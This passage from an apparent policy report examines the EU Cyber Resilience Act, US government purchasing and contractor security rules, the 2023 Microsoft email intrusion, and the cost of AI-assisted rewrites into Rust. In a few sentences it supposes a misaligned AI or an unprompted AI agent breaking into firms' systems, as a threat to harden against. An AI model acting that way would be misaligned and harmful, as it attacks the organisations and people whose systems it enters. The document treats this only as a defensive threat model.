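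The maker chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement that led vendors to look for lenient laboratories under the Common Criteria. The Act provides some protection against this: a maker must declare that it has not applied to another assessor for the same examination, assessors must give the authorities lists of the certificates they refuse, and their staff's pay can't depend on the results. But a maker can still go first to the assessor reputed to be the most lenient.

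A maker that breaks the main requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €600 million. Authorities can also order a dangerous product off the market, which may worry a maker more than the fine.

Whether a security rule changes makers' behaviour depends on how likely they think a penalty is. The firm in the earlier worked example would be $50,000 worse off if it raised its security spending from $90,000 to the social optimum of $190,000. A $1 million fine for not doing so would make the increase worthwhile only if the firm thought the chance of being fined was above 5%. As with a safe harbour, a standard weaker than the firm's existing practice would not change what it does.

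### The reporting clock

Two kinds of event trigger a report. One is a vulnerability that the maker knows a malicious actor has exploited. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security, for example an intruder slipping code into the maker's updates. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the timetable, which starts when the maker becomes aware of the event:

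- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the fuller notification

Suppose a router maker learns at noon on Monday that criminals are using a flaw in its product. It must send the early warning by noon on Tuesday and the notification by noon on Thursday. If it has a patch the following Monday, the final report is due two weeks later. It must also tell the affected users. The first two deadlines run from when the maker learns of the attacks, so a maker that monitors its products badly will report them later.

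The report goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA at the same time. The national team passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold. This could help operators protect themselves before a patch exists, for example by disconnecting a device.

ENISA opened its reporting platform on the day the duty began. According to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026), the first version is in English only, and makers have to type each report into a web form because the platform can't yet accept reports directly from their systems. A maker that picks the wrong country's team may have to submit again. The platform also doesn't yet take voluntary reports, such as those about near misses. These are ordinary problems for a new government system, but typing reports by hand would become a burden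 if AI made attacks much more frequent. The Commission has until 11 September 2028 to publish an assessment of how well the platform works.

The Act leaves open whether an AI agent that breaks into a system without being told to is a "malicious actor". A maker would be unwise to treat this ambiguity as a reason not to report such a break-in. Other operators would most need to hear about incidents of this kind.

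### How the rules move money

The Act makes vendors spend money on security if they want to sell, without raising a tax or funding repairs. Vendors can recover the cost from customers, and since their competitors face the same rules, a careful vendor has less reason to fear that a careless one will undercut it.

The earlier example of two booking programs shows how this could repair a market for lemons. The secure program, which cost $160 per user to supply, disappeared because clinics that couldn't recognise it would pay only $150. If enforcement made 80% of programs secure, clinics would pay up to $180 and the secure vendor would make a profit. The vendor would break even at 60%, so enforcement wouldn't have to be perfect in this example.

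The insecure vendor still saves $80 per user by skipping the security work. With 10,000 users, it would gain $800,000 by cheating, so the expected penalty would have to be larger than that to deter it.

Some of the Act's benefit should reach countries outside the EU that have no such law, because a company that repairs a flaw for its European customers has already paid for most of the work and can send the same patch to everyone else at little extra cost. However, a maker might still sell a cheaper, less secure device in those countries.

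### What the Commission expected it to cost and save

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) puts the total cost of compliance at up to about €29 billion, or about 2% of the market's turnover of up to €1,485 billion. If makers passed on the whole cost, a €100 device would cost about €102.

To reach this figure, the Commission assumed that developing an average product costs €140,000 and that secure development adds 30.5%, or €42,700. It assumed that half of makers already did this work. It then added the cost of testing products and of the documents and reports:

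| Type of cost | Estimate |
|---|---:|
| Secure product development | €13.1 billion |
| Testing and assessment | €8.1 billion |
| Documents and reporting | €7.8 billion |

The European Commission expected businesses to save between €180 billion and €290 billion a year from fewer security incidents. It based this estimate on a finding that Microsoft had cut critical vulnerabilities by 66% after adopting a secure development process in 2004. If the half of makers without such a process did equally well, vulnerabilities overall would fall by 33%. The Commission got the higher figure by assuming that incidents would fall by the same proportion, and the lower one by assuming that only 62% of incidents come from vulnerabilities, which gives a reduction of about 20%.

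The Commission then applied these percentages to the total cost of incidents. Nobody had measured that cost for the EU, so the Commission used a survey by the German trade association Bitkom, which put German companies' losses at about €220 billion a year. It scaled this figure up by Germany's share of the EU economy, which implies losses of roughly €880 billion a year across the EU.

That number is probably much too high. The German total covers theft, industrial espionage and sabotage in general, and includes €30.5 billion for patent infringements and €22.7 billion for sales lost to counterfeit products. Secure software would not prevent most of these losses. The Commission acknowledged that using the survey would probably overstate the savings. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / European cyber resilience act* (2022), an opinion from the Commission's internal reviewers,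 rated a draft of the assessment "positive with reservations".

Even so, if only a fifth of the losses in the survey were relevant, the lower estimate of the Act's benefits would still be €36 billion a year, more than the total cost of compliance. The survey also covers only companies' losses, so it leaves out harm to patients and households. The 33% figure is more doubtful, because Microsoft was a rich company responding to a crisis, and a small maker that does just enough to earn the CE mark may achieve much less.

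Fewer vulnerabilities may not mean proportionately fewer break-ins either. The Commission suggested that the effect could be larger than 33%, because attackers often need several flaws in a row. But an attacker with thirty ways into a network would still have twenty after losing ten. In the earlier example, an AI attacks 100 firms and has a 2.5% chance of breaking into each. Cutting that chance by a third would lower the AI's chance of getting into at least one firm from 92% to about 81%. The Act could easily be worth its cost against ordinary crime and still give little protection against a capable misaligned AI.

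### What the Act leaves out

Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from everything except the duty to report, unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date. A security patch does not normally count as a substantial modification. This is sensible, because otherwise a vendor could avoid the new rules by leaving old products unpatched. A new feature can count if it changes the product's purpose or raises its risk, so some vendors may stop adding features to old products.

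The exemption applies to each individual item, so a company can't keep supplying new routers of an insecure 2025 design in 2028. But routers that people bought in 2025 can stay in use, and the only new duty anyone has for them is to report attacks.

Protection also ends with the support period. The maker must, where feasible, notify users that support has ended by displaying a message, and the Act encourages the maker to consider releasing the code so that others can maintain it. An owner who bears little of the risk from an old router will probably keep it despite the message. A maker that goes out of business only has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users.

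Many online services are also outside the Act. The vendor of a records program has to meet the requirements if a hospital installs the program on its own servers, but if the hospital uses it through a website, the vendor is usually providing a service, which comes under a separate EU directive on operators. That directive also governs the security of a company's own network, even if the company makes products that the Act covers.

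### The PHP flaws under the Act

Most of the Act did not yet apply to the PHP flaws of 2026. Suppose it had applied in full since before the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024.

| Party | What it would have owed | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer contributors | Nothing | Nobody |
| PHP Foundation | A security policy, cooperation and reports of known attacks | Authorities |
| Company selling a product with PHP inside | Checks on PHP, a repair and free updates | Its customers |
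| The same company | A report of the flaw and a copy of any repair it wrote | PHP's maintainers |
| Web host running PHP on its own servers | Usually nothing under this Act | Nobody |
| Owner of an outdated website | Nothing | Nobody |

The PHP Foundation would probably count as an "open-source software steward", the Act's term for an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. Stewards must have a policy that encourages secure development and good handling of vulnerabilities, but the Act doesn't require them to repair a flaw by any date, and authorities can't fine them. The European Union kept these duties light to avoid driving people away from open source. The duties would not have settled the security team's disagreement over which repair to use.

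The heavier duties fall on companies that sell products containing PHP. They would have had to check that PHP was safe to use, for example by reviewing its record of security updates or by testing it. If they found a flaw, they would have had to fix it in their products, tell the maintainers and share any code they wrote. Without the duty to share code, a company would have had an incentive to fix only its own copy.

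The risk of fines also gives companies less reason to wait for somebody else to pay. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma with ten companies, there was a 21% chance that nobody paid for the repair. If expected fines raised each company's cost of leaving the flaw unfixed from $2 million to $5 million, that chance would fall to about 8%.

Whether the Act would have shortened the delay in this case is less clear. In 2024 mainly PHP's own developers knew of the suspicion, so most companies could not have known to repair the flaw. Researchers proved the danger in August 2026, but the information was under embargo. The Act's reporting deadline would not have applied yet, because good-faith research is exempt and attackers had not yet used the flaw. After the details leaked in October, a company that learned of a successful attack through its product would have had 24 hours to send a warning. That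 duty was already in force and also covers old products.

The Act could also make embargoes harder to keep. A distributor that receives a fix early has to protect its customers "without delay", but releasing it before everyone else is ready helps attackers, as happened when Chainguard published its fix. The Act supports coordinated disclosure and lets makers delay publishing details of a fixed flaw, but it doesn't specify how long a distributor may hold back the fix itself to protect other companies' customers.

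The Act's main effect on PHP would probably have been financial and slow. A company that promises five years of support for a product has a reason to care whether PHP will still have maintainers throughout that period. If the maintainers stop patching a version after four years, the company has to patch it for the fifth year or pay somebody else to, and several companies might share the cost. The Act also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security checks of open-source projects, which makers or governments could pay for. But once one company has paid for a check and published the result, the others can use it for free.

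Of the groups in the table, web hosts and website owners are the largest gap in the Act's coverage. A host that earns money by running PHP for thousands of customers does not sell PHP as a product, so the Act gives it no new reason to fund PHP's upkeep. The owners of the 758,000 or more internet addresses still running end-of-life versions of PHP would not have had to upgrade under the Act.

### Voluntary promises and duties on operators

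Governments have also tried asking vendors to improve without forcing them, and placing duties on the organisations that run important systems.

| Scheme | Who it covers | What backs it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's Secure by Design pledge | Software companies that sign | Publicity | Launched May 2024 |
| UK Software Security Code of Practice | Software vendors that choose to follow it | Customers' expectations | Published May 2025 |
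| NIS2, the EU directive on operators | Mostly medium and large organisations in important sectors | Fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, or more | National laws due October 2024 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and IT service companies | Fines of up to £17 million or 4% of turnover | Introduced November 2025 |
| US cybersecurity rule for water utilities | Public water systems | State inspections | Withdrawn October 2023 |

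CISA asked companies that signed its pledge to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including fewer default passwords and more customers installing patches. At the start, 68 companies signed. The pledge covers cloud services, which the EU's Act mostly leaves out. Its British counterpart has 14 principles. Such schemes are quick to launch and let careful vendors advertise their work. But when the Commission considered a voluntary approach for the EU, it expected the makers of the most troublesome cheap equipment not to join because doing so would not suit their business. The privacy seals had the same problem. Still, a company that has signed publicly may find it embarrassing to do nothing.

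The Cyber Resilience Act can make a vendor write a patch for a pump controller, but the water company still has to install it. NIS2 addresses this part of the shortfall by placing duties on operators. It requires around 110,000 organisations to manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and to report serious incidents. It also makes senior managers responsible for overseeing this work. In principle, an operator that ignored the Log4j patch for years could face a penalty even if no break-in had occurred.

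EU governments had to turn NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline. The directive also generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 employees. This spares small firms a burden but can exclude some of the least secure operators, such as small water utilities.

The American water rule shows how easily a mandate can fail. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. The agency relied on a new reading of existing law. Three states sued, two water industry associations joined them, and a court suspended the rule. The EPA withdrew it that October. In May 2024, the agency reported that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated older legal requirements, such as having a complete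 risk assessment, and that some still used default passwords.

The utilities' complaint about cost had some merit. If basic security cost $100,000 for a utility with 2,000 customers and $5 million for one with a million, the small utility would have to charge each customer $50, ten times as much as the large one. A mandate can make the small utility spend the money, but it doesn't make the work affordable.

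### Paperwork, small makers and a shared list of flaws

Critics of product rules worry that makers will spend their money on documents instead of security. The Commission's own figures partly support them, since testing, assessment, documents and reporting account for about 55% of the expected cost, and documents and reporting alone for about 27%. But testing can find real flaws, and an accurate list of components would have saved many organisations time after the Log4j disclosure. AI can now draft much of the paperwork cheaply, which lowers the burden but also makes a well-written file weaker evidence that a product is secure. Authorities will learn more by testing products themselves than by reading files.

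Compliance costs are also harder on small makers. On the Commission's averages, a maker starting from nothing would pay €42,700 for secure development, €18,400 to check its own product and about €12,600 for documents and reporting. The total of €73,700 per product works out to about 74 cents a unit if the maker sells 100,000 units, but about €74 if it sells 1,000. More than 99% of the makers are small or medium-sized firms, so some niche products will probably disappear.

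The European Union gives the smallest firms simpler documents and lower assessment fees, and does not fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still meet the security requirements. This seems right where their software controls something like a water company's pumps. Some of the cost also falls where spending has been lowest. The Commission estimated that testing a router costs about €126,000, of which makers already spend 90%, and that testing connected garden equipment costs €25,000, of which makers already spend 20%. Makers would therefore spend an extra €20,000 on the garden equipment, compared with €12,600 on the router.

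The reporting rules create a security risk because they collect information about flaws that attackers are using and that may have no patch yet, then spread it among many national teams. An intruder who got into the platform could learn of flaws to exploit. The risk is lower than it would be if makers had to report every flaw, because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw reported. The early warning can also be brief. In exceptional circumstances, a national team may delay sharing a report on security grounds, according to the European Commission's web page on the reporting duties, *Cyber Resilience Act*. ENISA notes that a separate 2026 regulation sets out the conditions.

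These safeguards don't remove the danger. A flaw does much more harm when every criminal can use it than when one spy agency uses it against a few targets, and AI can now build an attack from fairly little information. Whether the platform is worth that risk depends on how many operators use the warnings to protect themselves, and on how well ENISA and the national teams protect their own systems.

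### More than five years from proposal to full application

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the first draft of the Act, dates from 15 September 2022, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU adopted the Act in October 2024, and its main requirements start in December 2027, five years and three months after the proposal and about twenty months after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview.

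Even then, the Act will improve security only as fast as owners replace their devices. If they replace a tenth of them each year and every new device complies, half of the devices in use will meet the requirements by December 2032. Industrial equipment will take longer. Cheap AI tools for finding flaws in the devices that don't comply already exist.

Some of the benefit should come sooner, because a company designing a product for sale in 2028 has to plan for the requirements now and may use the same code and security team for its older products. The reporting duty also started fifteen months before the rest, which suggests that lawmakers can bring urgent parts forward. But the wait was long because makers need time to redesign products, standards bodies have to write the detailed standards, and EU countries have until 11 December 2026 to try to ensure there are enough assessors. Starting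 earlier could have left sound products waiting for a certificate.

A narrower law can take effect sooner. Britain's rules for consumer devices came into force in April 2024, less than two and a half years after the bill was introduced in November 2021. They ban universal default passwords, and they require makers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply updates. But they set no minimum period for those updates, and they did nothing for the devices already in people's homes.

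## Security conditions in government purchasing

The EU's product law will take more than five years from proposal to full effect. A government can act faster as a customer, because it can add a security condition to its next contract without passing a law.

The benefit can spread well beyond the government. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs about 170 hospitals. If it refuses to buy a records system until the vendor rewrites the part that opens outside files, the vendor does the work once, and a county hospital that uses the same system gets the safer version in its next update, without having to ask for the change or know that it was needed.

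### When a vendor will meet the demand

A vendor will accept a security condition if the government's business is worth more than the condition costs. Let R be the vendor's yearly sales, s the government's share of them, and m the fraction of each sale left after the cost of supplying it. The vendor gains from complying if the yearly cost of doing so, C, is less than m × s × R.

Software costs little to copy, so a vendor might have a profit margin of 70% on additional sales. If it sells $1 billion a year, 5% of it to the government, the government's business is worth $35 million a year, and the vendor will accept a security condition that costs $10 million. A vendor with the same percentages but only $10 million in sales gains $350,000 a year from the government. If the condition costs it $1 million, it will stop selling to the government and leave its other customers with the old code.

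The large vendor might also make a special government version. If that costs $4 million instead of $10 million, the vendor saves $6 million and its other customers don't benefit. Maintaining two separate programs is often expensive, so it is much easier for the vendor to keep one and charge extra for its security features.

The government also has to be able to catch a vendor that takes the money but skips the security work. And the vendor has to believe that the government would stop buying from it if it refused the condition. If the vendor thinks there is only a 20% chance of that, refusing costs it an expected $7 million a year, less than the $10 million cost of complying.

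### What American vendors had to sign

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to network software from the company SolarWinds. Thousands of customers installed the update, including several US agencies. President Biden responded with Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. According to NIST's *Summary Report Progress Implementing Section 4 Executive Order*, the order addressed a software supply chain that often lacked transparency, enough attention to resisting attack, and adequate controls against tampering.

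In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued memorandum M-22-18. It required agencies to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed secure development practices written by NIST. CISA published the standard form for this statement in March 2024, and agencies had to start collecting it in June for critical software and in September for other software.

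A company executive signed the form, declaring that the company protected the systems it used to build its software, made a good-faith effort to keep the software's components trustworthy, checked for vulnerabilities with automated tools and gave outsiders a way to report flaws. A company that couldn't declare all this could submit a plan for fixing the gaps. The form didn't require the product to be free of serious flaws, and usually nobody outside the company checked the answers.

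President Biden tried to add checks on software vendors' security statements in Executive Order 14144, issued four days before he left office in January 2025. Vendors would have had to send CISA evidence along with their statements. CISA would have validated a sample, and the government would have published the results. President Trump removed these provisions in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306, before they had taken effect.

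The statements became optional on 23 January 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) withdrew M-22-18 and its companion memorandum. Vought, the director of OMB, called the old processes "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Under the new memorandum, M-26-05, each agency must keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware and write security policies that match its own risks. It may still ask for the form or for a software bill of materials.

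Vought has a point about the form, since a signature is weak evidence of security. The form had not been in use long enough to show whether it reduced vulnerabilities. M-26-05 also covers hardware, which the old memoranda neglected. An agency that runs satellites may well need different assurances from one that pays pensions.

However, the change weakens the government's bargaining position. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes it as a move away from a standardised, government-wide approach. In the example above, the government's business was worth $35 million a year to the vendor. If twenty agencies each buy an equal share and set their own conditions, each agency's business is worth only $1.75 million a year, so none can get the $10 million improvement alone. The vendor may also have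 to answer twenty different questionnaires.

The reversal also gives vendors a reason to delay complying with the next condition. Suppose a vendor would have to spend $10 million once to keep federal business worth $4 million a year. The spending pays for itself only if the condition lasts at least two and a half years, but the duty to collect attestations for critical software lasted only about nineteen months.

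### Checks on defence contractors

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to deal with contractors' unreliable promises to meet security requirements. Defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information already had to follow a NIST standard with 110 requirements. Under CMMC, many would also have to pass an outside assessment before they could win a contract.

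CMMC covers a contractor's own network, so it does less for other organisations than a safer product would. A county hospital gains little when a maker of aircraft parts secures its office computers. But the programme reaches thousands of small operators that might otherwise neglect patching, the step that AI has done least to make cheaper.

The first phase began in November 2025 and relied mostly on self-assessment. The next phase was due to make outside assessments a general requirement on 10 November 2026, but the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, suspended it on 13 July. Contractors must still protect the data and assess themselves, and the department will carry out some assessments itself.

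The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the department cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and a severe shortage of assessors. It also cites Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. If the firms are otherwise alike, the outside assessment adds about $205,000, a third of the total. The suspension therefore leaves honest firms with most of the cost, while a dishonest firm can avoid nearly all of it by falsely giving itself a good score.

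SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. Many came from contractors that would have had to pay for certification. On the other side, Travis writes in *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance* that self-assessment has already failed in the defence industry and that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". Travis runs the body that accredits the assessors, so he also has an interest in the outcome.

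Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants CMMC to rely less on assessments of a firm's security on a single day. She seems right, since a contractor can pass in March and miss a critical patch in April. Continuous automated checks could be cheaper and harder to cheat. By late October, the department's reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

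### Fines for false promises

The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law from the American Civil War, against contractors that lie about security. The Act lets it recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A private citizen can bring the case and keep part of the money.

In November 2026, the aerospace company ILC agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The government alleged that ILC billed for work between 2018 and 2024 while knowing it did not meet the contracts' security requirements. Starks (2026) reports in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet* that ILC's parent company settled without admitting liability. Philip Root, ILC's former director of cybersecurity, will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the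 settlement, for reporting the matter.

Such a reward partly solves the problem of checking compliance, because the head of security knows which plans exist only on paper, while an outside assessor sees what the company chooses to show. The government also doesn't have to show that anyone broke in, so it avoids having to prove causation, which defeats many private lawsuits.

Settlements vary widely. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026) announces a payment of $2,042,518 over one defence contract. A firm could save perhaps $388,600, the estimated cost of compliance with a self-assessment, by ignoring the requirements. A $2 million penalty would deter that firm only if it thought its chance of being caught was at least 19%. With a $13 million penalty, the threshold would be 3%. A small firm might not be able to pay either sum.

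Both cases concerned contractors' compliance with security terms in their contracts. A $9.8 million settlement with Illumina in July 2025 dealt more directly with insecure products. The Justice Department alleged that Illumina had sold agencies DNA sequencing machines with software vulnerabilities and lacked an adequate product security programme. The company denied the allegations. Illumina sells similar machines to laboratories and hospitals, so better software for the government would help them too.

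The government can use the False Claims Act to penalize a vendor for breaking a security promise only if it asked the vendor to make that promise. Agencies that stop collecting the attestation form lose one of these promises, though they can still sue over other terms in their contracts.

New rules may add to the security promises contractors must make. A June 2026 proposal would require civilian agencies' contractors to safeguard sensitive information, as defence contractors already must, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army's Janus Program* (2026) describes another proposed rule that would cover contracts for some off-the-shelf technology. The second rule would matter more for hardening in general, because ordinary customers buy the same products.

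### Microsoft, a supplier that is hard to leave

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US ambassador to China and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

All of this email was on Microsoft's servers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the attackers had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's systems used to confirm users' identities. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and had not yet automated the process. By the time of the Board's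 report, the company still didn't know how the attackers had got the key.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. The Board also quoted Bill Gates's 2002 email telling staff to choose security over new features, and found that the company had since "drifted away from this ethos". Microsoft's security had improved after the worms of the early 2000s, but the improvement did not last by itself.

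The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of who had opened which emails, and its security team had written an alert based on that log. British victims didn't have the enhanced logs, which made the attack harder for British officials to investigate. So a demanding customer had obtained better security from Microsoft without improving it for other customers.

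In July 2023, under public pressure after the intrusion was disclosed, Microsoft agreed with CISA to give customers worldwide more of these logs at no extra charge, which ordinary purchasing had not achieved. The Board recommended that all cloud providers do the same. The mechanism worked as intended, but only after a scandal, and the change cost Microsoft little because the logging software already existed.

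The Board's larger recommendations had much less force. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive to publish a reform plan with specific dates and consider delaying new features until security had substantially improved. It asked CISA to check the large providers' practices every year and publish the results, including any refusals to answer. But the Board could not fine Microsoft or cancel a contract, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all of the Board's members in January 2025.

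Microsoft's president told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Embarrassment in front of its customers may have been enough to prompt these steps, even though few of them could leave. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company would have done anyway.

The federal government still has some bargaining power over Microsoft but often uses it to get lower prices. In September 2025, its central purchasing agency negotiated discounts that it expected to save about $3 billion in the first year. The package included some security tools. The agency could also have used its bargaining power to ask for a list of security improvements with a date for each, perhaps in return for a smaller discount.

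Some governments can leave a major software supplier. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025, mainly to save money and become independent of foreign suppliers. The US federal government is far larger than a state government, but a buyer can credibly threaten to leave without moving everything. It can open its next new service to competition and keep its data in formats that a rival can read.

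### Purchasing rules in Europe and Britain

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, EU governments will soon have to ensure that public buyers consider the Act's security requirements when choosing products, including how well the maker handles vulnerabilities. NIS2, the EU directive on operators' cybersecurity, also requires each country's cybersecurity strategy to address security conditions in public purchasing.

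These provisions leave a lot of discretion to the EU's more than 250,000 public purchasing authorities. On its own, a town that needs a parking system can't demand much from a software company. EU law also requires purchasing conditions to relate to what the authority is buying, so the town can insist on secure parking software but generally can't make the vendor improve its other products. Others benefit only if the software they use shares the improved code.

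Britain has used a simpler condition since 2014. Suppliers for many central government contracts that involve personal data or IT services must hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials or show equivalent protection. The certificate covers five basics: firewalls, secure settings, security updates, access control and protection against malicious software. Suppliers must install fixes for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days, and remove unsupported software or isolate it from the internet.

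The 14-day rule sets a deadline for operators, who often delay installing patches. The basic certificate relies on a questionnaire that an outside body reviews, while a more expensive version includes technical tests. Britain issues tens of thousands of certificates a year but has more than five million businesses, so most firms never face the condition. Like CMMC, the scheme mainly protects the supplier's own computers and does little to secure the code the supplier sells.

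### Code with no seller

A purchasing condition works only if someone agrees to it. When an agency downloads a free library, it signs no contract with the maintainer and has no payment to withhold. The American attestation rules therefore exempted open-source software that agencies obtained directly.

If a vendor builds an open-source library into a product, the agency buying the product can place the security condition on the vendor. Executive Order 14028 took this approach but called for assurances about a product's open-source code only "to the extent practicable". The attestation form didn't require vendors to fix a component's flaws for everyone or to pay the maintainer.

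A stronger contract could require the vendor to repair serious flaws in the open-source components it uses within a set time and offer the repairs to the original projects. That would bring paid engineers to some code that now depends on volunteers. It could also overwhelm maintainers with patches from dozens of vendors, each trying to meet its own deadline. The contract would work better if vendors could also comply by paying for the maintainer's time, since review is often the slowest step.

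### How much hardening purchasing could pay for

The US federal government spends roughly $100 billion a year on information technology, much of it on staff, services and keeping old systems running. The research firm Gartner put global software spending at about $1.2 trillion in 2025. If a quarter of the federal money buys software, the government accounts for about 2% of the market.

The formula for a single vendor gives a rough ceiling on what vendors would spend to meet the government's security conditions. With m at 70%, federal software purchases of $25 billion are worth $17.5 billion a year to vendors, so they would spend at most that much to keep the business. This is of the same order as the €13.1 billion that the European Commission expected secure product development to cost under its new law. But the ceiling assumes that all agencies act together, detect every vendor that breaks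 the conditions, and would stop buying from it. If vendors saw only a 20% chance of losing the business, the ceiling would fall to $3.5 billion.

The attestation form required far less than this, and even that could not be sustained. The money would also be unevenly spread, because government buyers matter a great deal to makers of operating systems, cloud services and office firewalls, but hardly at all to makers of cheap webcams. Government buyers could therefore improve software that a misaligned AI would encounter in almost any large organisation, but many poorly defended devices would remain for it to exploit.

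Purchasing conditions could improve security quickly where they apply, even before most contracts include them. If contracts last five years and end at an even rate, a condition introduced in January 2027 will be in only 40% of them by the end of 2028. But a vendor that sells everyone the same code has to improve it for the first important renewal, and its other customers get the improvement when they install the update.

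## What full hardening would cost and who is paying for it

Product rules and purchasing conditions lead vendors to pay for security, but they do little for code written by volunteers or for a water company with no security staff. Governments, companies and charities could pay directly to secure these. Whether they could pay for enough of this work depends on the total cost, and estimates for rewriting old code alone differ by a factor of several thousand.

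### What it costs to rewrite a line of code

In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach quotes an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old software in a safer language would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. He manages a programme on translating old code at DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. He doesn't name the source of the estimate or say what it covers. A trillion dollars is about ten times the US federal government's annual spending on information technology.

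A plan from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would cost a thousandth as much per line. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose a non-profit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030 into Rust, a programming language that rules out most errors in how a program uses memory. The budget is about $98 million over five years, or roughly $1 a line. Of that, 71% would go to staff, 10% to grants for maintainers and only 5% to AI.

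Engineers have since tried AI rewrites on large programs. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of code in the Zig language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating them in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others looked for reasons it would fail. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner, who created Bun, thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. At the Great Refactor's budgeted rate of $280,000 per engineer, including benefits, their work would have cost $840,000, or about $1.57 a line.

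GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), puts the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents per new line.

| Estimate | Cost per line | At that rate, a billion lines | Main costs left out |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Industry figure quoted by Wallach, by hand | $1,000 | $1 trillion | Unknown, because it has no breakdown |
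| Sumner's estimate for Bun, by hand | about $1.57 | $1.6 billion | A year without new features or repairs |
| Great Refactor, AI and staff | about $1 | $1 billion | Users' cost of switching, later upkeep |
| Bun, AI only | about $0.31 | $310 million | Engineers' time, later reviews and upkeep |
| GitHub's Copilot agent, AI only | about $0.15 | $150 million | Engineers' time, upkeep |

Most of the gap between $1,000 and 31 cents is not due to AI. On Sumner's figures, AI made the Bun rewrite about five times cheaper, while the two estimates for work by hand differ by a factor of more than 600. Bun was an unusually easy case. Its tests contain over a million checks, and because they are written in a different language from Bun's own code, the team could run them on both the old version and the new one. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely concludes that a similar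 rewrite needs tests this good, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work.

Much old software has neither the tests nor the engineer that Bun had. Wallach points out that if the code is the only description of what a program should do, it isn't clear what an "equivalent" translation would mean. He expects evidence of equivalence to be harder to produce than the translation. Translating a neglected C library would therefore probably cost much more per line than translating Bun did. It may still cost far less than $1,000 a line, but no one has shown this for old code on a large scale.

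### Testing, switching and upkeep

The Great Refactor's budget includes 15 Rust engineers to check the translations. If they work for all five years, each would have to check about 1.3 million lines a year, or 6,000 every working day. Nobody can read that much code carefully, so the plan depends on automated checks. Bradley and Sastry concede that even extensive tests may not prove that a translation matches the original. The plan's $5 million AI budget also looks small, since translating 100 million lines at Bun's rate would cost $31 million. Falling AI prices could close that gap.

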